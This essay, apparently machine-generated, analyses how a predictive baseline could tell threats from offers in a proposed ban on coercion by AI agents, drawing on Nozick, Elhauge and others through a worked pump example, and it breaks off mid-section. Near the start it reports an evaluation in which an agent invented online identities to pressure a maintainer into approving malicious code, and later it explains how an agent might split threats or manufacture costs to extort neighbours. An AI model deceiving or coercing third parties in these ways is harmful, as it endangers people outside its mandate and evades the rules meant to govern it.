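# Predicted conduct as the baseline for telling threats from offers in a ban on coercion by AI agents

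## How does a baseline separate a threat from an offer?

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what another person does. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides it into two types. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when someone pushes another person to the floor or locks them in. Volitional coercion works through the person's own choice, usually by a threat, so that they must do a certain thing to avoid harm. Threats are harder to forbid than physical coercion because a rule against them has to define a threat, and much ordinary bargaining closely resembles one.

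The definition would matter in practice if everyone had a highly capable AI agent that negotiated, bought and sold, wrote to strangers and ran equipment on their behalf. The person an agent serves is its principal, and anyone else its actions affect, such as the principal's landlord or the family next door, is a non-principal. An agent built only to get results for its principal has a reason to frighten non-principals whenever that is the easiest way to get those results. One remedy would be a rule that forbids all such agents from coercing non-principals.

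That rule is a proposal for a future order, but companies already publish rules of conduct for their own models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. The proposed rule would bind every agent, whoever built it. Agents already put pressure on outsiders, at least in testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026, run with some safety filters switched off, in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI classes this as social engineering, which is a kind of deception, so the incident is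 evidence of pressure but not of threats.

### One form of words, two kinds of proposal

A rule against threats cannot distinguish them from offers by their wording, because both are proposals, in which one party (the proposer) says it will do one thing if the other (the recipient) complies and another if not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion* gives their common structure: P will bring about consequence C if and only if Q does A. The "if and only if" combines two conditionals, one for each choice open to Q.

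An armed robber tells a passer-by that he will harm her unless she hands over her valuables. A salesman tells a customer that he will provide a holiday only if the customer pays. Both men attach a consequence to a choice to make one option more attractive than the other, and both hope to be paid as a result. Even the robber's traditional line, "your money or your life", is ambiguous, because a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug could say the same to a patient, who might welcome the offer.

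The wording of the two proposals doesn't show which is a threat, so most philosophers since the 1970s have tried to tell them apart by comparison with a baseline, a state of affairs that represents the recipient's situation apart from the proposal. They take the outcome the recipient likes less and check whether it leaves her worse off than the baseline. For the passer-by, that outcome is being harmed. People who keep their valuables are not normally hurt for it, so she is worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and the robber has made a threat. For the customer, the outcome is going without the holiday. The salesman has made an offer, because people do not normally receive holidays they haven't paid for and a customer who refuses is therefore no worse off than the baseline.

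The two-step procedure compares only the disliked branch with the baseline. This matters for proposals that promise a reward for compliance and a harm for refusal, which philosophers call "throffers". They count as threats because refusal leaves the recipient below the baseline, however generous the reward. This is clearly the right result for a rule on AI agents, because otherwise an agent could turn any threat into an offer by adding a small payment.

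*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues that any theory that explains coercion by the change in the recipient's situation needs a baseline to distinguish hard bargains from robberies. In Anderson's example, someone longs to own a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, and the bookseller who owns it sets a very high price. Most people would agree that the bookseller has not coerced the would-be buyer, who is no worse off than before they spoke, even though it is in some sense true that the bookseller is demanding an exorbitant sum and threatening to withhold the book.

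Anderson would rather look at the coercer, and wants an account of the power that coercers draw on. A man with a real gun and a child with a water pistol can say the same words with the same intentions, but only the man can coerce anybody. This is a serious rival to the whole baseline approach. It is less clear how far facts about power would help to sort the proposals of a single powerful agent, which may drive a hard bargain on one occasion and make a threat on another.

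### Nozick's conditions

The baseline came into the discussion with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" of 1969, which set the terms for nearly everything that analytic philosophers have written on the subject since. Nozick wanted necessary and sufficient conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's somewhat simplified version, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A;
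2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do A;
6. part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Nozick reached his conditions by repairing an earlier definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and the course handout *Coercion* (2026) follows the repairs one at a time. Suppose someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means that he will shoot. If the hearer sees a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a warning about it and stands still, nobody has coerced him, so Nozick requires that the recipient know of the threat. A hearer who understands the threat but complies only because defiance would upset the speaker isn't coerced either, so the sixth condition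 ties the recipient's reason for complying to the threatened consequence itself.

In a third case, P tells Q, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off," and Q stops talking because of this announced consequence. Nozick denies that this is coercion, since continuing to talk to someone who couldn't hear would not have harmed Q. He therefore adds that Q must expect to end up worse off by defying P. The account now depends on what Q's situation after defying P is compared with.

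A ban on coercion by AI agents would mainly need Nozick's way of recognising a threat, not his whole list of conditions. The fifth and sixth conditions settle whether the threat worked, but an agent has to know whether it may make a proposal before anybody has answered it. Most philosophers agree with Nozick that coercion must succeed to count as coercion, though Grant Lamond and others distinguish completed coercion from the coerciveness of an attempt.

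### Two readings of "expected"

Nozick's baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if the consequence it attaches to refusal would leave the recipient worse off than that course of events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each of these adjectives can refer either to what is likely to happen or to what ought to happen. For example, a parent who says "I expect you home by ten" may be setting a rule rather than making a prediction.

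The baseline can be predictive, meaning what the proposer would have done without the proposal, or moral, meaning what the proposer ought to have done or what the recipient has a right to. (Kiener calls the first kind "statistical", which suggests a record of past behaviour more than a forecast of one particular act.) The two baselines often give the same answer. A robber who demands money at gunpoint is making a threat on either one, because strangers do not usually shoot people who decline to hand over their money, and they ought not to. An employer who tells an idle worker to work or be dismissed is not making a threat in the relevant sense on either baseline, because employers usually dismiss workers who refuse to work, and most people think that they may.

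In another of Nozick's cases, a man is drowning, and someone in a boat says he will pull him out in return for a promise of payment. On a predictive baseline, this is a threat if boatmen routinely rescue swimmers, because the boatman would be withholding a rescue that was coming anyway, and an offer if they routinely row past. On a moral baseline, it depends on whether the boatman owes the swimmer a rescue, regardless of what boatmen usually do. The two baselines differ most clearly when the proposer's habits are themselves wrong. Nozick's slave owner, for example, proposes to omit a customary beating in return for a service, which the predictive baseline classifies as an offer.

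A proposal can also count as a threat on the predicted baseline but not on the moral one. Nozick imagines a drug dealer who regularly supplies a customer, and who one day refuses to hand over the drugs unless the customer beats somebody up. Refusal would leave the customer worse off than in the usual course of business, so Nozick finds a threat here (together with an offer, since people do not normally receive drugs for beating others). Yet it is hard to believe that the customer had a right to the drugs, and if he had none, he faces no threat on a moral baseline. *Coercion* questions Nozick's verdict and compares a shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it steeply. The new price may be a bad or even unfair offer, but it is surely no threat. According to a companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt uses the example of a merchant who raises his prices to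 make the same complaint, that what is "normal and expected" is too unstable to serve as a baseline.

The shopkeeper example does show that the word "predictive" has to be used carefully. The predictive baseline, as defined here, is what a party would have done on this occasion if it had made no proposal, not what it has usually done in the past.

When the predictive and moral baselines conflict, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the owner is making a threat. Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree, and he proposed settling every case by the recipient's preferences. But people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility that cuts off customers who do not pay their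 bills would seem to be threatening them, as would many other ordinary businesses. Nozick's rule avoids this problem, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid moral judgements, because one has to work out the moral baseline before one can tell whether it differs from the predictive one.

### What a predictive baseline promises

Designers of rules for AI agents have good reason to avoid a moral baseline. The leading account that uses one is Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing it will leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be. This often depends on whether the proposer would be violating the recipient's rights. Wertheimer developed the view by surveying how American courts reason about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. Judges can use statutes and precedents to determine who has a right to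 what, but an AI agent that deals with strangers under many legal systems, for principals of every political conviction, would often have to decide this for itself. Parties to a dispute frequently disagree about their rights, and an agent devoted to one of them might well resolve doubtful cases in its principal's favour.

Another worry about moralised views is circularity, which Kiener lists among the standard complaints against them. If a threat coerces only when it is wrongful, then an agent told not to coerce learns little more than that it should not make wrongful threats, and it still needs another source to learn which threats are wrongful.

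The predictive reading seems to need only facts about what the agent would have done if it had made no proposal. Two people who disagree entirely about property could in principle agree on those facts. Predicting this also looks unusually tractable for software, since engineers can inspect a program and run it again, which nobody can do with a robber. But this is only a hope, and there are reasons for caution even setting aside who would make the prediction.

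A morally neutral test also catches threats that most people approve of. "Drop the gun or I will shoot" is a threat when a police officer says it, just as a robber's demand is. Defenders of non-moralised accounts regard this as a point in their favour, since both look like coercion. It is a problem for a ban, because someone would have to write exceptions for justified threats, and doing so would bring back some of the moral argument that the predictive baseline was supposed to avoid.

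Defenders of these accounts also often concede that the accounts cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. This matters less for a ban on coercion by AI agents than it would elsewhere. Mitchell Berman has argued that people use claims about coercion for several separate purposes, including condemning an interference, reducing the blame of the person who gave in, and cancelling that person's consent. The ban needs to serve only the first purpose, although a court ruling on a contract that an agent obtained by coercion would also need to decide whether the consent was valid.

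Anderson wants an account free of moral premises but sees reasons to doubt that a completely value-free one is possible. Judging whether the recipient is "worse off" already requires some view of what is good for them. He adds that one can still compare accounts by how heavily they rely on contentious moral claims. The hope is then the fairly modest one that a predictive baseline might let a rule against coercion work with far fewer such claims than a theory of rights would require.

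## What exactly does the predictive test compare?

The predictive test compares two forecasts of the recipient's welfare. One assumes that the proposer makes no proposal, and the other assumes that the proposer makes it and the recipient refuses. Each forecast is an expected value, which is an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. ("Expected" has none of the moral sense here that it had in Nozick's "expected course of events".) If W₀ is the recipient's expected welfare with no proposal, and W_R is the recipient's expected welfare after refusing, then:

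shortfall = W₀ − W_R

The proposal is a threat if the shortfall is greater than some margin m. Otherwise it is an offer.

### The pump case

Suppose an AI agent, A, manages land for its principal and runs a pump there. As a side effect, the pump drains the neighbouring field, which belongs to Ben. Ben is a non-principal and has no contract with A. His season is worth 100 to him if the pump runs and 40 if it doesn't. The pump earns A's principal 20 over the season and costs 5 to run, so it makes a profit of 15 even if Ben pays nothing. A tells Ben that it will keep the pump on only if he pays 30.

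Nobody can be certain what A would have done if it had said nothing. Its electricity contract may be up for renewal, for example, and a high enough price would make the pump unprofitable. Let p be the probability that A would have stopped the pump anyway, and q the probability that A stops it after Ben refuses. Stopping the pump lowers Ben's welfare from 100 to 40, so his expected welfare is 100 − 60p if A makes no proposal and 100 − 60q if he refuses one. His shortfall is the difference, 60(q − p).

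A's demand is therefore a threat if the harm is sufficiently more likely when A makes the demand and is refused than when A makes no demand. If m is 10, q must exceed p by more than one sixth. So if A is certain to stop the pump after a refusal, q is 1 and the demand is a threat whenever p is below 5/6.

| What A would do | p | q | Ben's shortfall | Result with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pumping if silent, stop if refused | 0 | 1 | 60 | threat |
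| Stop with even odds if silent, stop if refused | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | threat |
| Very probably stop if silent, stop if refused | 0.9 | 1 | 6 | offer |
| Keep pumping if silent, very probably keep pumping if refused | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | offer |

The cut-off at 5/6 makes the test stricter than it may look. If A was 80 per cent likely to stop the pump anyway, the demand is still a threat, because by refusing it Ben would lose a one-in-five chance of free drainage, which is worth 12 to him. Yet most people would say that A "would have stopped" the pump.

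### Contrived and credible threats

The legal scholar Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, draws a similar line without probabilities. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had no threat been possible. If the act would have occurred anyway, he calls the message an uncontrived warning. He developed the distinction to explain when American courts refuse to enforce agreements obtained by threatening a lawful act. The distinction does not depend on the message's wording or the sender's purpose, although if the sender had no other reason for the act, that is good evidence that it would not have happened.

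One can check a case by ranking the outcomes for the proposer. A's principal gets 45 if Ben pays, 15 if the pump runs and Ben doesn't pay, and 0 if the pump stops. A would have kept pumping without payment, so its demand is a contrived threat. If electricity cost 25 instead of 5, the same outcomes would be worth 25, −5 and 0. A would then have stopped the pump without payment, so the same message to Ben would be a warning.

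Whether a threat is contrived is a different question from whether it is credible, meaning that the proposer would carry it out if refused. In the pump case, credibility depends on q and contrivance on p. Although stopping the pump loses A's principal 15 either way, q can be much higher than p, because making a threat can change what the proposer later does. Elhauge gives several reasons for this. The proposer may want a reputation for carrying out its threats, or may have bound itself in advance. People who back down also lose face. Pride may not move an AI agent, but honesty could have the same effect. If A's developers have trained it never to say anything false, it has to stop the pump once it has threatened to and Ben has refused, so q rises to 1 while p stays the same.

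The formula can classify a bluff as an offer. If A tells Ben that it will stop the pump but would keep it running, then q and p are both 0, so the shortfall is 0 and the demand counts as an offer, even though Ben may well believe A and pay. The simplest repair is to set q to the higher of the probability that A would stop the pump and the probability that its message conveys to Ben. Alternatively, a separate rule against deception could cover bluffs. From here on, q is 1 unless stated otherwise.

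Using expected values does deal well with unlikely but terrible harms. Elhauge imagines someone who holds a gun to another person's head to make him change a contract, with only a 1 per cent chance that she will fire. Most people would sign. This would not count as a threat if the test were whether she would probably fire, but it does under expected values, because the expected loss is one hundredth of the value of a life, which is far above any sensible margin.

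### What the formula leaves out

Ben's reason for paying is a separate quantity. The economist Myerson (2018) writes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. If r is the probability that A stops the pump even after Ben has paid, the matching figure for Ben is 60(q − r), and it makes sense for him to pay if this is more than 30. This expression doesn't include p, so when q is 1 and r is 0, Ben has the same reason to pay whether A would have run the pump for another decade or was about to scrap it. That a recipient gave in, or felt he had no choice, therefore doesn't show whether he faced a threat.

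The formula also ignores the size of the demand. It covers only what happens if Ben refuses, so his shortfall would be the same if A asked for 59 instead of 30. Elhauge would take some account of the price. In one of his examples, a supplier has agreed to sell castings at 50 cents. The cost of metal then rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75, while rivals charge 55. The supplier may really have been unwilling to deliver at 50, but it would presumably have delivered at 55, so Elhauge treats the demand for 75 as contrived.

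If electricity costs 25, a payment of just over 5 would keep A's pump running. With no proposal at all, the pump stops and Ben gets 40, so the demand for 30 is an offer. But if A had been able to ask only for what it needed, Ben would have paid and kept nearly 95. Compared with that outcome, refusing the larger demand leaves him about 55 worse off. Elhauge's stricter reading makes sense for people who already have a contract. Between strangers, it would classify most hard bargains as threats, including the bookseller's exorbitant price for a first edition of Mill, since the bookseller would probably have sold for less. "No proposal" must therefore mean no proposal of any kind, and a rule also meant to stop extortionate prices will need a separate provision.

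The formula needs one correction. Suppose the pump is running, and Ben can earn 100 by growing barley or 60 by growing rice. A offers him 20 to grow barley, which he was going to do anyway. To refuse, Ben would have to grow rice, which would leave him 40 worse off than if A had never spoken. According to the formula this is a threat, although A has only offered him money.

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, traced this kind of error to an earlier formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Steiner compared the recipient's two options under the proposal with the single course of events that would have followed without it. Stevens pointed out that this comparison doesn't show what each option would have been worth without the proposal, so he used four values: complying and refusing, each with and without the proposal.

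The predictive test only needs to hold the recipient's action fixed, with both forecasts assuming that the recipient does what refusing would involve. Rice is worth 60 to Ben after he turns A down, and would have been worth 60 if A had never written, so the shortfall is zero. This correction doesn't change the result in the original pump case, because Ben would not have sent A 30 without being asked.

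### Whose valuation counts, and why there is a margin

The formula measures the recipient's welfare as the recipient values it. If A's valuation counted, A could persuade itself that a wet field would do Ben good. Market value would be a better measure but could still leave out much of what the field is worth to Ben, for instance if his grandfather planted the orchard in it. Stevens also measures everything by its desirability to the recipient, and accepts the odd results, such as that "I will kill you if you do that" is an offer to somebody who wants to die, whatever the speaker intended.

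A drawback is that Ben has a reason to exaggerate. A rule could reduce this problem by holding A only to what it knew, or could have found out, about Ben's interests. The difference between the field's rental value when drained and when undrained would be some evidence of those interests.

On a predictive baseline, p is the probability that the proposer would really have acted, whatever the recipient believes. A timid neighbour who always fears the worst therefore gets the same protection as a confident one. In another of Stevens's cases, the recipient's beliefs fix the baseline instead. She already believes that the speaker is going to kill her whatever she does, so she sees a threat to kill her if she does one particular thing as a welcome offer.

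The margin is there mainly because p and q will be estimates. Without it, A's demand would be a threat whenever someone's estimate of q slightly exceeded their estimate of p, so estimation errors would make many honest warnings break the rule. An error of 0.05 in the difference between the two changes Ben's shortfall by 3, which is well within a margin of 10. Contract law has a similar threshold. Elhauge explains that a party pleading duress generally has to show that the threatened act would have left it significantly worse off. He defends this threshold on the grounds that courts sometimes mistake warnings for threats, litigation is expensive, and small harms do not justify the risk of such errors. He accepts that some contrived threats of small harms will go undeterred as a result.

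Stevens's example of a threat to give someone "the rough edge of my tongue" would probably fall below most margins, which seems tolerable. A more worrying problem is that an agent could divide a large threat into small ones. Suppose that Ben's season lasts 100 days and that he loses 0.6 each day without the pump. Every morning, A could propose to run the pump that day for a small fee. Ben's loss from each refusal would be far below the margin of 10, but after 17 days of refusing he would have lost more than 10, and by the end of the season the whole 60. Elhauge notes that people who withhold performance of a contract commonly do so one day at a time, partly because the victim loses so much each day. The test would have to add up the shortfalls from connected proposals. It might also set m as a share of what the recipient has, because a loss of 10 matters much more to someone with 15 than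 to someone with 10,000.

### What does "without the proposal" mean?

So far p has been the probability that A would have stopped the pump "anyway". People who write about threats use at least five versions of this counterfactual. These versions usually give the same result, so showing how they differ takes a slightly contrived case.

Suppose A runs four identical pumps, each draining a different neighbour's field, and Ben is one of the neighbours. Each pump earns 20 and costs 5 to run, so A's total profit is 60. A then gives up its cheap electricity contract, which raises the cost of running each pump to 25, so each one loses 5. It does this only because it plans to demand 30 from every neighbour and wants to be able to say truthfully that it can't afford to pump for free. If all four pay, A's profit rises to 100. Ben knows nothing about the electricity contract when A tells him that the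 pump draining his field will stop unless he pays.

One possible baseline is what Ben expected before he heard from A. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts that focus on the recipient typically compare the proposal with the situation before it. Ben's pump has run every season and he expected it to go on running, so by this standard A's demand is a threat. Elhauge finds this baseline in parts of Nozick's essay and objects that it would condemn far too much. Almost everyone with a contract expects the other side to perform until they hear otherwise, so every unwelcome surprise would be a threat, even if the supplier really had no choice.

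Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, looks at the proposer's incentives instead. In a threat, the proposer says he will do something he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. If he would have a reason to do it anyway, Schelling suggests the word "warning". For example, a householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is usually making a threat. Elhauge interprets this as a baseline set just before the proposer speaks. By the time A writes to Ben, A would lose 5 by running his pump without payment and nothing by stopping it. A would therefore stop it, so its message is only a warning.

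Schelling writes that when a commitment comes before the message, the commitment is the first act in the process of threatening, and the message is "in effect" a warning. He was explaining how threats work, not proposing a rule. An AI agent that checked only its latest message against his definition would find nothing wrong with writing to Ben.

Elhauge asks what the proposer would have done if it could not have communicated a threat. A would then have had no reason to give up its cheap electricity, since doing so turns a profit of 60 into nothing if no neighbour pays. The pump would have kept running, so the demand is a threat. Elhauge discusses a nearly identical tactic, in which a party raises its own costs to make its threat of non-performance credible, and concludes that the threat is still contrived.

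The difference in timing also matters in a pair of cases from Stevens. In one, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says "Your money or your life". In the other, he first tells her that he is going to kill her, and demands her money some time later. This later demand gives the second traveller a way to survive that she did not have just before it, so Stevens classes it as an offer. He thinks the two highwaymen are morally no different, and concludes that some offers are coercive. Elhauge's baseline would avoid that conclusion, because a highwayman who wanted only money and could not have threatened anyone would never have announced a killing.

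Another suggested baseline, from discussions of blackmail in decision theory, is what the proposer would have done if it had thought that the recipient did not respond to incentives. This is often the same as Elhauge's baseline, but not for the four pumps. If A had thought that Ben alone would never pay, it would still have given up the cheap contract to put pressure on the other three, because their pumps would bring in 25 each, or 75 in total, more than the original 60. Ben's pump would have stopped anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off than this baseline. Elhauge's baseline gives a different answer because it removes the threats to the other neighbours as well. This reading is based on his treatment of reputation, in which nobody in the no-threat world could build a reputation for carrying out threats, so nobody would act for the sake of one.

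Imagining an unresponsive recipient helps when A makes no explicit threat. Suppose A says nothing, switches off the pump and waits for Ben to arrive with money. A might have done this even if it couldn't communicate a threat, but it would have had no reason to if it thought Ben would never pay. The drawback is that "unresponsive" is ambiguous. Ben would be ignoring incentives whether he never paid, always paid or tossed a coin to decide, and A might treat him differently in each case.

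Stevens reports that Harry Frankfurt proposed comparing the recipient's options under the proposal with what they would be if the proposer did not intervene in the way the proposal describes. This works well for "I will give you ten dollars if you do it". In the pump case, the result depends on what counts as intervening. If A intervenes by running Ben's pump, the field would stay wet without the intervention and the demand is an offer, but if A intervenes by switching the pump off, the demand is a threat. Stevens shows that the same problem arises with any proposal not to intervene. For instance, Frankfurt's basic comparison makes it an offer when a parent says that a child will get no pocket money unless she behaves.

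Frankfurt tried to repair the comparison by adding three conditions. Withholding a benefit is a threat if the recipient can't get it elsewhere, needs it, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return. Stevens replies that a debtor who won't repay a million dollars until her creditor does her a favour is making a threat even if the creditor is rich and doesn't need the money. The third condition is a more serious problem for a ban on coercion by AI agents, because an agent would have to judge what is fair before it could tell a threat from an offer, and a predictive baseline was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

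| Meaning of "without the proposal" | Ben's pump | Ben's shortfall | Is the demand a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ben expected beforehand | runs | 60 | yes |
| What was in A's interest just before it spoke (Schelling) | stops | 0 | no |
| What A would have done if it could communicate no threats (Elhauge) | runs | 60 | yes |
| What A would have done if it thought that Ben would never pay | stops | 0 | no |
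| What happens if A does not intervene (Frankfurt) | either | 0 or 60 | depends on the description |

A rule that said only "without the proposal" would therefore leave p undefined in exactly the cases where a clever agent had changed its own situation before making the proposal. Of the five baselines, Elhauge's gives the most convincing answer about the four pumps, since A gave up its contract only to extract money from its neighbours. It is also harder to apply than Schelling's, because it requires knowing why A had the costs it did on the day it wrote to Ben, as well as what those costs were.

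### Is there a default at all?

All of these baselines assume that there is some fact about what A would have done. One doubt about this comes from decision theory. When Ben reads the demand, he already knows that A did not stay silent. A's silence is now as imaginary as a stranger handing Ben 1,000 for nothing, so it is unclear why he should compare the demand with one and not the other. He needs some default, because otherwise A's leaving his field alone would look like charity. But "threat" may merely be what people call a proposal that they instinctively feel they should reject. If so, the familiar advice never to give in to blackmail is of little use, because the whole difficulty is in recognising blackmail.

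The doubt is stronger when the proposer is a program. If A's code determines that it demands money in these exact circumstances, then the statement "in these circumstances, A demands nothing" contradicts the code, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

People often work out what would have happened if A had not written to Ben by imagining the world as it was, changing A's decision and as little else as possible, and asking what happens next. This fairly describes how people reason, but it doesn't explain why the nearest imaginary world should matter to someone who has to act in the real one. The test could instead compare Ben's prospects immediately before and after the message arrives, so that a message is a threat if it makes them worse. But that makes Ben's prior expectations the baseline again, so the objection about unwelcome surprises applies again.

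A better reply is that Ben can influence whether A makes a demand. If A had been sure that Ben never pays demands of this kind, A might well not have made one, but no policy of Ben's would have produced the stranger with 1,000. A's silence is therefore relevant to Ben in a way that the imaginary gift is not, even though neither happened. This also fits how people feel about threats and trade. Ben would like extortionists to go to someone else, but he would be sorry if an honest drainage contractor did.

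Decision theorists may still want a formal theory of counterfactuals, which this reply doesn't provide. The need is less pressing for a ban on coercion by AI agents, because the ban has to guide A before it writes to Ben, when saying nothing is one of the options A has to evaluate anyway. An investigator who examines the case afterwards has a harder task, because they have to say what a program would have done in a situation that its own code may have ruled out.

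## Why forbid only harms the agent would not otherwise have caused?

A ban based on the predictive test would still allow some alarming warnings. If A was going to stop the pump anyway, it could tell Ben so and ask him for 30 to keep it running, and Ben would lose his drainage if he couldn't pay. Elhauge defends this leniency by arguing that a rule against warnings brings about the harm the recipient fears, while a rule against contrived threats leaves him as he was and prevents no deal worth having. Elhauge wrote about contracts and government benefits, but the pump case is enough to check most of his steps.

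### What follows if A may not speak

Elhauge compares three outcomes: things go on as they are, the recipient gives in, or the proposer carries out the act. The table gives the value of each outcome when running the pump costs 5, and when a higher market price for electricity has raised that cost to 30.

| Outcome | A's principal, cost 5 | A's principal, cost 30 | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump runs, Ben pays nothing | 15 | −10 | 100 |
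| Pump runs, Ben pays 30 | 45 | 20 | 70 |
| Pump stops | 0 | 0 | 40 |

At both costs, Ben likes free drainage best, then paid drainage, then none. Any recipient who gives in to a threat ranks the outcomes in this order, because he would not give in if he preferred the threatened act, and nobody would need to threaten him if he preferred the new terms to the old ones. Only A's ranking changes. At a cost of 5, A prefers running the pump unpaid to stopping it, so its demand is a contrived threat, but at a cost of 30 it prefers stopping the pump, so its demand is a warning.

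Suppose the pump costs 30 and a rule forbids A to tell Ben that it will stop pumping unless he pays. A will not go on pumping for nothing, since its principal would lose 10. It switches the pump off, which leaves its principal with 0 and Ben with 40. If A had been allowed to send the message, they could have had 20 and 70. The rule spares Ben an unpleasant message but leaves him 30 worse off. Free drainage was no longer available to him whether or not A sent the message, even if that was what he wanted.

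A warning has this benefit only if it is accurate. Elhauge discusses a New Jersey case in which a divorcing couple wanted to escape a contract to buy a new house. They told the builder that they would complete the purchase and then resell to somebody undesirable, which would lower the value of his neighbouring land. The court held that such a threat was wrongful if malice was its only motive, even though the resale would have been lawful. Elhauge points out that an ordinary sale might also have gone to an undesirable buyer by chance. If the odds of this were even, the couple could properly have told the builder so, but not that it was certain. Similarly, if there is an even chance that A will stop the pump, it may say so and offer to guarantee the drainage for 20. Ben would then get 80 for certain instead of an average of 70, and if he refused, his chances would be unchanged.

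Now suppose the pump costs 5 again and a rule forbids A's demand. A keeps pumping, because 15 is better than nothing, and Ben keeps his 100. Elhauge says this may be enough to justify the ban if the law's purpose is simply to protect the recipient. He goes further and claims that the people who would have made the threats also gain from the ban, at least from their standpoint before they sign a contract.

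His main example is a 1902 federal appeals court case. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco to work in Alaska for 50 dollars each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. Once there, the men refused to work for less than 100 dollars. The company had invested 150,000 dollars in a cannery and could not find another crew in time, so it agreed, but the court refused to enforce the increase. The fishermen said they had been given defective nets, but the trial court did not believe them. On the trial court's findings, Elhauge thinks the threat was contrived, because walking out would have cost the men their wages and their fare home.

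If courts upheld such increases, he argues, companies would offer fishermen less from the start and spend less on canneries, and a fisherman's labour is worth less without a cannery. He then changes the facts so that a rival firm in Alaska offers the men 90 dollars. Now they really would leave, assuming they couldn't be made to pay damages. If the law stopped them from warning the company, they would earn 90 dollars instead of 100, and the company would have no crew.

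### Bonuses instead of threats

Elhauge argues that a ban on contrived threats would not prevent useful changes, because a change worth making can always be bought instead. If the proposer gains more from the change than the recipient loses, a payment between those two amounts leaves both better off.

Suppose A's principal would gain 25 from laying a pipe across Ben's field, and the pipe would cost Ben 10 in lost crops. A could get Ben's permission by threatening to stop the pump, since he would rather lose 10 than the 60 he would lose without the pump. A could also offer him 15, and he would accept. If the pipe would cost Ben 30, the threat would still work, but he would refuse any payment up to the principal's gain of 25. Banning the threat therefore prevents the pipe only when Ben would lose more from it than the principal would gain.

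This assumes that the two sides can agree on a price. A may not know whether the pipe would cost Ben 10 or 20. If it offers 12 and he holds out for 24, a worthwhile pipe may never get built, whereas a threat to take away 60 would have settled the matter at once. Elhauge's claim that a ban will never prevent a beneficial change is therefore too strong, though capable agents that can bargain with little effort would make such failures rarer.

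A's original demand for 30 does not change total value, because Ben loses what A's principal gains. While the pump runs, at a cost of 5, Ben and the principal have 115 between them whether or not Ben pays. Value is lost when people act to enforce or avoid such demands. If A has committed itself to stopping the pump and Ben refuses to pay, the total falls from 115 to 40. Ben might also spend 25 on his own drain to avoid paying 30, although A's pump already made one unnecessary.

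### Demands for more than the minimum

When the pump costs 30, a payment of just over 10 would keep it on. A's demand for 30 therefore passes the simple predictive test but fails Elhauge's stricter version. The same is true of the supplier's demand for 75 cents for castings it had contracted to sell at 50. The buyer could not simply switch to the supplier's rivals because they needed several months to deliver, but their price of 55 cents indicates how much was needed to cover the more expensive metal.

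The castings example comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Elhauge uses it to explain why courts consider whether new terms are fair even when the party demanding them had a genuine reason not to perform. On his account, a price is fair if it is no higher than the minimum needed to secure performance.

His welfare argument gives this stricter version less support. If A may ask for 10 but not 30, the pump runs either way, and the rule only moves 20 from A's principal to Ben. That may be good, but it doesn't prevent a loss to both. There is also a risk that an agent unsure whether it may ask for 12 will play safe and switch the pump off without asking for anything.

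Another difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to Ben, who values drainage at 60. If every demand above 10 is contrived because A would have settled for 10, then Ben's refusal to pay more than 20 is contrived because he would have paid almost 60. Elhauge recognises this symmetry in negotiations over a surplus that neither side could get elsewhere. He says his test is "not helpful" there and that courts should enforce the resulting contracts. A's pump can drain only Ben's field and Ben has no other pump, so their bargain looks more like one of these negotiations than like the supply of castings. The simple test is easier to defend for agents dealing with strangers.

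Elhauge does limit prices where an accepted price already exists. In 1849, three whaling ships found a fourth stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its oil for very little at a so-called auction. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the sale. Salvage law set a default reward that would have made taking the oil profitable, so Elhauge concludes that the three ships would have taken it on those terms. He accepts that this result depends on having a known and suitable price. Shavell (2007) treats such cases as holdup, in which someone accepts a very disadvantageous demand, and argues that holdup may justify voiding contracts or capping prices. A rule for AI agents could include such a price limit without calling every high price a threat.

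### The Medicaid ruling

Elhauge also uses his test to explain how American judges already decide cases. His leading example is *NFIB v Sebelius*, the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act. The Act expanded Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. A state that refused the expansion could lose its existing federal Medicaid money as well as the new money.

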